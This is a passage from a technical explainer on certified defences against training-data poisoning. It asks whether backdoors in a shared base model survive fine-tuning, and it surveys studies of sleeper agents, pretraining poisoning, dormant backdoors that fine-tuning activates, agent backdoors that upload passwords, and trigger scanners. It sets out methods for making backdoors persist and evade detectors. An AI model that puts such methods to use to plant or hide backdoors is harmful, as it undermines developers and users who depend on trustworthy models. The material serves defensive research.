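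Levine and Feizi pushed the idea to its limit on a simpler task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They sorted all 13,007 training images into two clusters without using the labels, then gave each voter a single labelled image, which it used only to guess which digit each cluster stood for. The ensemble was right on 95.5% of test images, and every correct answer had a radius of 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the labels. Because the clustering separates most 1s from 7s without labels, almost half the labels can be wrong with little effect. The radius does not cover an attacker who alters the images to corrupt the clustering.

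Sharing can also raise the radius while making the ensemble less accurate. In an experiment on the MNIST handwritten digits with 3,000 voters and shared features, giving every voter the same random seed raised the median radius from 645 to 663 but lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 93.9% to 91.6%. The individual voters became slightly more accurate, so Levine and Feizi concluded that the common seed had made the voters' outputs more correlated.

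### A borrowed image encoder

*Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) takes its shared features from CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI had pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that a small classifier can work with.

Their ensemble used bagging, which is similar to partitioning but trains each voter on a random draw from the labelled data. The draws overlap, so one poisoned image may reach several voters. The certificate accounts for this, but it is probabilistic, and each certified size has up to a one in a thousand chance of being wrong.

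STL10, one of the paper's datasets, has 5,000 labelled training photographs in ten classes. When each of the 1,000 voters trained a network from scratch, the ensemble was right on 55.9% of test images, and its correct answers could withstand 2.8 poisoned examples on average. With CLIP, accuracy rose to 97.9% and the average certified size to 68.8. Those averages are from the paper's introduction; its results table lists 5.0 and 70.3, a gain of about fourteenfold. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy rose from 7.2% to 62.9% and the average certified size from 0.06 to 19.5.

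The reason is much the same as for Levine and Feizi. Voters trained on small sets are poor and disagree more, which leaves little margin, but good features let a voter learn from a handful of labels. Freezing CLIP and fine-tuning a copy for each voter gave nearly the same certificates, with average certified sizes of 70.3 and 71.0 on STL10. The frozen version took 21.5 megabytes of storage and the fine-tuned version took 338 gigabytes, so a developer who considers only the certificate and the storage cost will freeze the encoder.

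Liu and colleagues also tried a system with no trained voters, in which all the learning takes place in the encoder. The system finds the labelled images whose features are closest to those of the test image, and each votes for its own label. With CLIP's features, it classified 96.3% of STL10 images correctly, with an average certified size of 138.7, about twice that of bagging.

Liu and colleagues assume that the encoder's developer pretrained it "in non-adversarial settings". They acknowledge that attackers can poison or backdoor encoders, but they treat the encoder's security as "beyond the scope of our work", and the certified sizes do not cover CLIP's pretraining data. They also computed certificates for images with a small white patch in one corner, a common backdoor trigger, and the average fell only slightly, from 70.3 to 69.9. This shows that the patch has little effect on voters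 built on the real CLIP, but it is not evidence about an encoder whose supplier had trained it to respond to the patch.

### TextGuard and FCert

*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides words, rather than examples, among the voters. A hash function assigns each word to one of several groups. The developer splits each training sentence into one fragment per group, gives each fragment the sentence's label, and trains one voter on each group's fragments. At test time the developer splits the input the same way and gives each voter only its group's fragment. A one-word trigger therefore reaches only one voter, however many training sentences contain it, so the budget counts trigger words rather than the poisoned examples that contain them.

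All the voters use BERT, a language model from Google. The developer can also sort the words in each fragment by their BERT vocabulary numbers, so that word order cannot act as a trigger. Pei and colleagues assume that the attacker poisons the training data "without affecting the training process or manipulating a trained model", and they leave attacks on the model itself to future work.

The vote count nevertheless gives some protection that this threat model does not require. Suppose the voters start from published BERT weights that contain a backdoor, and the attacker triggers it by inserting one particular word. Only one voter receives that word, so the others receive the same fragments as before and cast the same votes, whatever the shared weights contain. A backdoor triggered by a text's topic could still reach most of the voters, because many words reveal the topic.

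This protection lowers accuracy a lot because each voter receives only some of the words in a sentence. On a dataset of offensive comments, an undefended classifier was right about 95% of the time, while TextGuard with seven groups was right 83% of the time without an attack. In its stronger setting, where the attacker does not change any labels, TextGuard could guarantee 64% accuracy against a one-word trigger and 15% against a three-word trigger.

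Pei and colleagues offer two changes that recover accuracy but give up the proof. One gives every voter the whole test sentence, so a trigger for a backdoor in BERT would reach all of them. The other trains a classifier on the entire, possibly poisoned, dataset to identify likely trigger words, and splits only those words among the groups. Poison could influence that classifier and, through it, every voter, so Pei and colleagues are right to exclude this change from their certified results.

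*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) uses no voters and is designed for users with only a few labelled examples of each class, such as five. A base model turns the examples and the test input into features. For each class, FCert measures the distance from the test input to every example, discards the largest and smallest distances, and averages the rest. It predicts the class with the smallest average. With five examples and two discarded at each end, only the middle distance is left. An attacker who poisons two of the five can raise it no further than the largest of the original distances. Comparing such worst cases between classes gives the certificate.

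Every distance depends on the same base model. Wang, Zou and Jia used CLIP, Meta's DINOv2, and text models that Google and OpenAI offered only through an online interface, so a user could not examine the weights. They assume that the base model is "pre-trained and shared by a trusted party", so their attacker cannot change its weights but does know them. They leave a certificate for a compromised base model to future work.

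They give two reasons for this. The targeted attacks on base models that they cite affect only a few chosen inputs, and the untargeted attack they cite requires the attacker to compromise the whole pretraining dataset. Neither reason applies to backdoors, which can affect any input that carries the trigger. In the language-model experiments described earlier, planting a backdoor took only about 250 documents.

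### Certificates for generated text

In generated text, changing one token can alter everything after it. In Ghitu and Wicker's basic method, the voters choose one token at a time, the ensemble adds the winning token to the text, and every voter continues from there. A guarantee for the first ten tokens is then only as strong as the weakest of the ten votes. If the poisoning stays within the amount that vote can tolerate, no earlier token can change, so each later vote still starts from the text that the certificate assumes.

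A stability guarantee means that no poisoning within the budget can change the output. A validity guarantee means that no such poisoning can produce an output from a list the developer has declared harmful. Stability is often more than a developer needs, since an answer that begins "To clean the surface" may be just as safe as one that begins "You should clean the surface".

Suppose twenty voters choose the next token. Twelve vote for A, seven for B and one for H, a harmful token that loses ties. Changing three votes from A to B makes B the winner, so the output is stable against only two changes. For H to win, it has to overtake both A and B. Six changed votes can bring H to seven, but A or B will still have at least seven, so the attacker needs a seventh change. The ensemble is therefore valid against six changes.

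Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, generalises this calculation. It moves votes from the leading output to the harmful one until the leader is level with the next-highest output, then reduces both together, and so on until the harmful output wins.

The tool-calling experiment's median of 249, out of a possible 250, is a validity result in which every other valid tool call counts as a harmful output. It does not rule out an attack that produces a malformed call, which might be a nuisance but would not send money to the wrong account. The ensemble called the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model without fine-tuning. Running 500 voters one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3.

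In a second set of experiments, Ghitu and Wicker studied preference tuning, which teaches a model to prefer some answers to others. They split a dataset of human preferences from Anthropic into 20 shards and used DPO to train 20 voters from each of three base models. They define the certificates as "specific to manipulations of preference datasets", so the budget doesn't cover anything the models learned before that stage. The table shows the share of prompts with a guarantee for the first token, using ordinary voting for stability and the new algorithm for validity.

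| Base model | Stable, 1 change | Stable, 9 changes | Valid, 1 change | Valid, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 100% | 54.8% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 100% | 26.2% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 100% | 38.6% |

The guarantees cover only the first part of an answer. The stable part averaged about six tokens against one change and half a token or less against nine. Validity lasted for 20 to 25 tokens against one change and eight or nine tokens against nine changes. Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised Gemma2-2B's stability against nine changes from 9.6% to 42.4%.

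Ghitu and Wicker also computed a collective certificate, for an attacker who has to succeed on many prompts with the same poisoned data. Under this certificate, first-token validity against nine changes was at least 92% for all three models. Because this attack is harder than attacking a single prompt, a bank worried about one particular payment should use the single-prompt figures.

### How much of the agreement comes from the base model

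A median radius of 249 means that nearly all 500 voters agreed on the typical prompt, even though each was trained on a different hundred examples. The shards may all have trained in the same behavior, or the voters may already have favored the same answer before fine-tuning. The certificate is equally valid in both cases, but if the agreement comes from the base model, tampering with that model could change the answer the voters agree on.

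Some evidence for inherited agreement comes from the preference-tuned ensembles. When Ghitu and Wicker certified five tokens at a time, later parts of an answer were more robust than the beginning. They found that the voters tended to converge on boilerplate, such as apologising and declining to help, and that small shards amplify the effect. A voter with little data probably stays close to the base model, so some of these stock phrases may well come from that model. But the voters could also have learned them in fine-tuning, since the preference data in every shard rewards harmless answers.

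The tool-calling results give a reason to doubt that shared weights alone make voters agree. Ghitu and Wicker ran a second version that froze the first 13 layers of the base model and used LoRA only on the last three. The median radius fell from 249 to 163 and accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, although these voters had more in common than the fully adapted ones. If shared weights alone produced agreement, the radius should have risen or at least stayed the same. It seems that voters with fewer trainable layers learned the task less well and disagreed more. Fine-tuning evidently produced a good part of the agreement in the full version, just as it produced much of the accuracy beyond the base model's 40%.

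Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the preference-tuned models with a backdoor, poisoning about 10% of the preference data. This put poison in nearly every shard, so the certificate gave no guarantee. The ensembles still resisted the attack far better than single models trained on all the data. The highest attack success rate for a single model was 48.9%, compared with 5.7% for the corresponding ensemble.

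Shorter training may also be part of the reason. Each voter trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, so the voters had less opportunity to move away from the base model. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of voting. If staying close to the base model protects voters from poison in their shards, it might also help a backdoor in the base model survive.

A large certified radius can simply mean that the fine-tuning data has little influence on the answer. CLIP is an extreme case. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini note that it classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without using any of that dataset's training examples. Poisoning those examples cannot change its answers, so their certified radius would be unlimited. Liu and colleagues' bagged classifiers, which did use the examples, reached 90.7% with an average certified size of 359. The two results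 may come from different versions of CLIP, but on these figures a developer would get higher accuracy and a larger certified radius by ignoring the training data.

A developer can check for this with fairly little compute by running the base model alone on the test prompts, then reporting the radii separately for prompts where the base model already gives the ensemble's answer and prompts where it doesn't. High radii in the second group would be good evidence that the voters had learned something from the shards.

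### Is the base model a separate problem?

There are good reasons to leave the base model out of the certificate. The developer cannot split pretraining data that someone else has already used, and the CIFAR-10 and STL10 experiments show that small shards without a good base model give weak voters and tiny radii. The fine-tuning data may also come from much less trustworthy people than the base model does. A proof that covers only the fine-tuning data is still useful, and the developer can use other methods to guard against poisoning in the base model.

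Researchers in differential privacy make the same trade-off when they apply their guarantee only to fine-tuning. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that language models fine-tuned this way have lost only a modest amount of performance. Private models can be far more accurate with pretraining than without it. According to *Position*, private training from scratch reached about 39% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, while a model pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% under a much stricter privacy guarantee.

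Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling a fine-tuned model "private" when its pretraining data gets "absolutely no privacy", though they do not dispute that the guarantee is correct for the fine-tuning data. One of their examples involves a real person, Peter W., whose phone number the language model GPT-2 had memorised from the web. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with an excellent privacy guarantee. When Peter W. complains that the model has completed his phone number, the company can only reply that the guarantee covers just the users' messages.

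One possible answer is to explain the guarantee better. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini reply that people already struggle to understand differential privacy, and that dividing data into two tiers makes this harder. The answer is stronger for poisoning certificates, because their main readers are developers, who can be expected to read a stated condition, but it works only if whoever publishes the number states the condition next to it.

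Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini warn that private data may look unlike web data. Later work that they cite got good results on medical images, close to those of non-private models, but did not compare them with private training from scratch. The warning also applies to shared base models in partition ensembles. CLIP's large gains are on everyday photographs, and a shared base model might help less with a bank's payment records.

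In one respect the objection is stronger for poisoning than for privacy. If GPT-2 outputs Peter W.'s number, the harm falls on someone the guarantee never covered, and the company's users still have the protection it promised for their messages. But a backdoor in the bank's base model changes the payment decision that the certificate is about. The bank can keep the two problems separate in its proofs, but it has to solve both before it can trust the decision.

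## What fine-tuning does to a backdoor in the base model

If the bank's base model contains a backdoor, the vote depends on how many voters still have it after fine-tuning on clean data. In experiments with single models, fine-tuning removed some backdoors, left others untouched, and activated a few behaviours that the base model had hardly shown. To estimate how many voters will keep the backdoor, the bank needs to know which of these cases its own fine-tuning most resembles.

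### How clean data can change a backdoor

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples. If the trigger never appears in those examples, the backdoor causes no errors for fine-tuning to correct. The model's response to the trigger can still change, but only as a side effect of learning something else.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a single layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Let xᵢ be the layer's input for clean example i, gᵢ the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output, and η the learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by

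ΔW = −η Σ gᵢxᵢᵀ,

so the layer's response to a trigger, whose input to the layer is t, changes by

ΔW t = −η Σ gᵢ(xᵢ · t).

The dot product xᵢ · t measures how much a clean example overlaps with the trigger. If it is zero for every example, the layer responds to the trigger exactly as it did before fine-tuning, however long the training lasts. Real triggers usually overlap somewhat with ordinary text, and a model has many layers that affect one another, so clean training tends to disturb a backdoor at least a little.

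Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, make a similar argument for a whole model. Their backdoor loss is low when the model readily produces the planted behaviour on triggered inputs. After one small step of training on clean data,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_b · g_c),

where g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. If the dot product is negative, the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is close to zero, clean training leaves the backdoor alone. If it is positive, learning the clean task strengthens the backdoor, even though no clean example contains the trigger.

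Whether a backdoor survives should therefore depend on its initial strength and on how well the two gradients agree. To test this, Zhan and colleagues made many versions of one backdoored model, varying one factor while keeping the other roughly constant. After the same clean fine-tuning, the versions with the weakest backdoors still showed the planted behaviour on 23% of triggered inputs, and those with the strongest on up to 95%. Backdoors also generally survived better when the gradients agreed more, though not in every comparison.

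The formula covers only one step, and the gradients change during training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a gradient similarity of 0.20 for a simple backdoor and 0.60 for one designed to persist. Both are positive, yet the simple backdoor's attack success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning, while the other's stayed at 100%. The paper compared gradients only at the model's last layer, not across all its weights, so its measure is not quite the quantity in the formula. Still, a developer shouldn't expect one early measurement to predict the result of a full training run.

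Clean data can also train directly against the planted behaviour without containing the trigger. For example, if a backdoor makes a model answer dangerous requests, examples of refusing such requests train against it.

### Poisoned pretraining documents

The earlier figure of about 250 documents comes from experiments with 72 models trained from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 100 documents were too few, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish in response to a trigger. The largest model's training data contained over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest model's. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

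That is the number needed to plant a backdoor. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor planted this way would survive realistic post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Its appendix describes smaller tests with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The researchers planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, by poisoning its pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the model on examples of German questions answered in English, which reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

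These examples trained the model to do the opposite of the planted behaviour. Training on the bank's payment records would probably not counter an unknown backdoor so directly, so the tests are weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning would remove one.

Less targeted training weakened the backdoor much more slowly. When Pythia's pretraining continued on clean text, the attack's success rate declined only gradually over at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The decline also depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier training data, although every version started with a success rate close to 100%. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B learned from poisoned fine-tuning data to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further fine-tuning on harmless instructions removed this backdoor only after about 100,000 examples.

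Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to follow poison from pretraining through to a finished chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), followed by preference tuning with DPO. They tested four behaviours, each in separate models.

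| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion weights leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Favouring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
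| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |

Three of the four behaviours persisted, but Zhang and colleagues count a behaviour as persistent if the poisoned model differs measurably from an unpoisoned one, even if the attack doesn't control most of the model's answers.

Post-training directly opposed the behaviour that disappeared, since the data included safe answers to harmful requests. It included no such examples to counter gibberish or prompt leaks. The trigger for harmful requests still often made the model's answers degenerate into nonsense. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the usual pretraining data, may not have been capable enough to give coherent harmful answers. A better-trained model might have kept this backdoor too.

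The gibberish backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data, about a million tokens, was poisoned. That is a little more than twice the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that planted a similar backdoor in the other experiments. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different documents and models, but it suggests that an attacker may not need far more poison to make a simple backdoor last than to plant it.

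### Tampering with a finished model

An attacker who supplies the weights can train the backdoor in until it works nearly every time, and can test it before releasing the model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions, and the behaviour survived safety training by reinforcement learning. The backdoors tended to persist better in larger models, and of the methods they tried, supervised fine-tuning weakened them most. Zhang and colleagues note as a limitation that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. The experiment is therefore a better model of tampered weights than of poisoned web pages.

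Later work has looked at what happens when a user fine-tunes a backdoored model for their own purpose. Cui and colleagues planted a backdoor that made three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, refuse to classify the sentiment of a sentence. They then fine-tuned the models on clean sentiment data, followed by programming and maths problems with some of the sentiment data mixed in.

The reported loss for ordinary backdoors is 50 to 70%, but individual results vary far more widely. In Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate of a simple backdoor fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and to 2% after the second. With a more carefully chosen trigger, it fell from 100% to 77% and then to 29%. Backdoors planted by editing the weights directly worked only 49 to 69% of the time at first, but still worked 51 to 55% of the time at the end. The backdoor designed to persist kept a success rate of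 99 to 100% in all three models.

Even the persistent design's success rate dropped to 67% in the 1.5-billion-weight model when the second round left out the sentiment data, and accuracy on clean sentiment sentences dropped to 81%. Mixing the sentiment data back in raised accuracy to 88% and the success rate to 100%. Developers often reuse old data like this so that a model doesn't forget earlier skills, but here doing so also preserved the backdoor.

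Fine-tuning on an unrelated task doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from whoever deploys it. In their tests, the backdoor worked up to 100% of the time before further fine-tuning, and about 40% of the time after they fine-tuned a backdoored model to classify news articles. That model's accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

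Zhan and colleagues studied software agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands. The planted behaviour was uploading a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server. They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 records of successfully completed tasks, then used reinforcement learning to reward the agents for fixing bugs. None of this training was malicious. The ordinary backdoor succeeded 100% of the time before fine-tuning. The table compares its success rate after fine-tuning with that of a version the researchers had refined to persist.

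| Model size | Ordinary, after supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Refined, after supervised fine-tuning | Refined, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening. Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the changes during reinforcement learning amount to only one or two inputs. Reinforcement learning used a hundredth of the learning rate used in supervised fine-tuning, which may partly explain why so little changed, but Zhan and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

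The rates also depend on where the trigger appears and whether the datasets overlap. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in a task, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model succeeded only 2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the data for planting the backdoor, fine-tuning and testing partly overlapped, the same kind of backdoor kept a success rate of 40% in that model and 49% in the smallest one. A bank that fine-tunes on private payment records is therefore probably better off than a developer who uses a popular public dataset that an attacker could have used too.

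Some of these backdoors would be hard to hide. Planting one in the 30-billion-weight model reduced the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 101 out of 300 to 20. A developer who knew how well the clean model performed would surely notice that, but someone downloading an unfamiliar model might have nothing to compare it with.

### Behaviours that fine-tuning switches on

A developer who thoroughly tests a base model before fine-tuning it can still miss a backdoor. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours that stayed almost entirely dormant until somebody fine-tuned the model on harmless data. The fine-tuning itself activates the behaviour, so the attacker doesn't need to put a trigger in the input.

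In one experiment, the planted behaviour was to advertise a fast-food brand by mentioning it in answers to unrelated questions. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned two small models for 2,000 steps on each of four public datasets and counted the answers that contained the brand.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
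| Maths | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Models without the planted behaviour hardly ever mentioned the brand after the same fine-tuning, so the datasets alone did not cause the mentions. Only the general instruction data left the behaviour dormant. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that this dataset works directly against the advertisement, presumably because it teaches the model to give ordinary answers to the kind of questions used in the test. The planted behaviours involving German answers and harmful requests also failed where the fine-tuning data opposed them.

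Another planted behaviour was the loss of safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, so the compromised model should be compared with a normal model after the same fine-tuning. The normal Llama 3.2 3B complied with 4.4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and with between 11.0% and 42.7% afterwards, depending on the dataset. The compromised version went from 3.1% to between 55.5% and 94.7%. Even the general instruction data activated the behaviour. Getting a model to refuse harmless questions was harder. The clearest effect came from maths data, which raised the refusal rate of the 1-billion-weight model from 1.8% to 25.2%.

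*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to backdoors that also need a trigger in the input. It reports that before fine-tuning, the compromised model behaves much like a clean one and can evade existing detectors, and that fine-tuning then amplifies the backdoor on various datasets. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's task in advance.

This result is awkward for a partition ensemble because the defence fine-tunes every member. If the bank's fine-tuning activates a dormant behaviour, it may do so in every member, and tests of the base model would have given little indication of it.

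### LoRA and full fine-tuning

A backdoor's survival also depends on whether the voters are trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LoRA and similar methods remove backdoors as well as full fine-tuning does. In one experiment with the language model LLaMA, full fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 14.19%. LoRA left it at 100%, and so did three methods that train only a few added prompt vectors.

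They attribute the difference to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old behaviour when training on a new task changes all its weights. This is usually unwanted, but it can remove a backdoor. With LoRA, a layer's response to trigger input t is W₀t + BAt. W₀ stays exactly as the attacker left it, so any correction has to come from the small matrices B and A. B starts at zero, and if the clean data never contains the trigger, training does not directly push BAt towards a correction.

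The gap was narrower for a trigger based on sentence structure, though LoRA and the other small methods still preserved more of this backdoor than full fine-tuning. The trigger worked less well after every kind of fine-tuning, possibly because similar sentences occur in ordinary training data. This explanation fits the single-layer calculation, in which clean examples change the response only if they have something in common with the trigger. When the attacker had planted the backdoor using the same data that the user later fine-tuned on, the average attack success rate in LLaMA was 99.52% after LoRA.

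*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) studies the same problem, assuming the attacker knows roughly what the user's task will be but can't access the user's data. Its goal is a modified LoRA that would overwrite the backdoor during clean fine-tuning, which standard LoRA often fails to do.

Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method that freezes part of the model. In their second round of fine-tuning, freezing kept the persistent backdoor at 100%, while updating all the weights on the same new tasks reduced it to 67%. But the partly frozen model also learned less, solving only 9.8% of the programming problems, against 45.8% for the fully fine-tuned one.

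LoRA has the opposite effect on dormant behaviours. Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the advertisement experiment on Llama 3.2 1B with different fine-tuning recipes, running each five times. The table shows the average share of answers containing the advertisement.

| Recipe | Medical questions | Programming | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, standard settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
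| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate five times lower | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate twice as high | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |

The most likely explanation for both findings is that LoRA keeps a model closer to its base model. If the base model already responds to a trigger, the voter probably will too. If the base model has a dormant behaviour that appears only after larger changes to the weights, LoRA is less likely to activate it. But LoRA isn't a dependable protection, because 8.8% is still about thirty times the rate before fine-tuning.

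The attack by Gloaguen and colleagues kept working in many fine-tuning settings, and they describe it as robust to the user's choices. But its success can still depend heavily on those settings. After fine-tuning on medical questions, doubling the learning rate cut the share of answers containing the advertisement from 43.6% to 0.6%. If all the ensemble members are fine-tuned with the same settings, the learning rate could determine whether the behaviour appears in nearly all of them or in hardly any.

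### From one model to a whole ensemble

None of these studies measured what share of voters keep the backdoor when a partition ensemble is fine-tuned from a backdoored base model. Any estimate of that share is therefore inferred from experiments on single models, most of which were fine-tuned on far more data than a voter gets.

The voters in these ensembles are fine-tuned on far less data than was used to weaken or remove the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors faded to between 7% and 20% after 3,000 updates on 5,000 task records, and removing the backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B took about 100,000 examples. Each of the bank's five voters has 200 examples. Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling voters had 100 each and used LoRA. On this evidence, a backdoor that works reliably in the base model would probably survive in most or all of such voters, unless their shards happen to contain examples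 that counteract it.

Training longer on a small shard may not make up for the lack of data. Zhan and colleagues gave their 7-billion-weight model another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, and the success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then continued training in two ways from a point near the end of that run. The rate stayed at 16% over 800 more updates on the same records, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new ones. Novelty may not fully explain the difference, because the new records came from failed attempts at tasks and the second continuation was longer. Still, a voter with 200 examples can only repeat them, while a single model trained on the bank's full dataset would see a thousand different ones.

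Splitting the data limits how many voters train on each example, whether the example is poisoned or opposes the backdoor. Suppose 100 of the bank's 1,000 examples contradict the planted behaviour. A single model trained on all the data would train on all 100, about the number that brought the German-language backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. With five voters, each would train on about 20 of them, and with 20 voters, about 5.

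Small shards could help against dormant behaviours. Gloaguen and colleagues report that the advertisement appeared after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and a voter with little data may finish training before then. Training the voters for longer to try to wear down an ordinary backdoor might give a dormant behaviour time to appear.

It is harder to judge whether the voters would behave alike. In the five repetitions with standard settings, the share of answers containing the advertisement had a standard deviation of only 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points, and with LoRA it was at most 0.6. This suggests that a recipe tends to activate the behaviour to a similar degree each time. Results varied more with other methods. With DPO, which Ghitu and Wicker used for their preference-tuned voters, the average was 12.0% and the standard deviation 6.2 points. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained the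 compromised model to imitate another model's outputs on maths problems, the average was 17.0% and the standard deviation 14.7 points. All these repetitions reused the same dataset, while an ensemble's voters learn from different shards, so they might vary more.

An attack success rate also differs from a survival share. Suppose each of twenty voters shows the backdoor on 20% of triggered inputs, like the 7-billion-weight model with the ordinary backdoor. If different inputs set off different voters, a typical triggered payment would get about four votes for the attacker's answer, and that answer would almost never win the vote. If the same inputs set off every voter, the attacker's answer would get all twenty votes on a fifth of the payments and none on the rest. Both cases fit the same 20% average rate, and none of the experiments shows which is more realistic.

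The second case is worse for the bank than the average suggests, because an attacker who can choose among triggered inputs would look for the ones that work. If a backdoor was designed to persist and every voter kept the 99 to 100% success rate that Cui and colleagues measured, the attacker would win almost every vote, whether or not the voters failed independently. Until the bank has measured its own voters, it would be sensible to assume a survival share close to one for a skilled attacker. A lower estimate would be reasonable for a crude backdoor if the bank used full fine-tuning and every shard contained plenty of data that opposed the planted behaviour.

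## Checking the base model and testing the ensemble

If the bank assumes a survival share close to one, it also assumes that any backdoor in its base model will decide the ensemble's vote. The bank can look for such a backdoor and measure how its own fine-tuning affects one. The easiest checks are on the weight file itself.

### Where the weights came from

Poisoned web pages are only one risk to a base model. The developer's staff and contractors can change the data, the training code or the weights, and anyone who breaks into a download site can replace the finished file.

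The bank can detect a replaced file by checking its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. In practice, nobody can make a different file with the same hash, so if the hash of the bank's copy matches the one the developer published, the copy is identical to the developer's file. The bank should get the published hash from somewhere other than the download page, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace a hash on the same page too. A digital signature avoids this problem because only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Anyone with the matching public key can check it.

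Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the training was clean. A developer who doesn't know that the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents will sign the resulting weights, and so will a malicious developer. The hash is still worth recording next to every certified radius, because the proof holds for one fixed set of base weights, which the hash identifies.

Model files can also contain malicious code that runs when someone loads them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for this, but treats backdoors in the weights as a separate problem. Malware scanners can't detect those backdoors because they consist only of numbers.

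If the pretraining corpus is public, the bank can remove fine-tuning examples that overlap with it and search it for any suspicious phrase that a scanner or an incident turns up. Without a phrase to search for, 250 documents among many millions are very hard to find. Publishing a corpus also doesn't prove that the published weights came from it. Somebody would have to repeat the pretraining to check that, which is the expense the bank wanted to avoid.

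### Scanning for triggers

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) searches for backdoors that give all text containing a trigger word nearly the same internal representation. Such backdoors can carry over to whatever task a user fine-tunes for. In a clean copy of the language model BERT, adding a word to a sentence barely changes its representation. The cosine similarity between the old and new representations is 0.97, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. In a backdoored copy, adding the trigger reduces this similarity to 0.08, and the representations of different sentences that contain the trigger become almost identical, with a similarity of 0.99. Patronus searches the vocabulary for words that have both effects.

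Patronus caught 435 of 436 backdoored models and flagged none of 15 clean ones, but all the backdoors came from two families of attack that produce the effects it tests for. Most of the models were small, and the largest, GPT-Neo, had 1.3 billion weights. The bank shouldn't expect the same detection rate for a backdoor triggered by a topic or a writing style.

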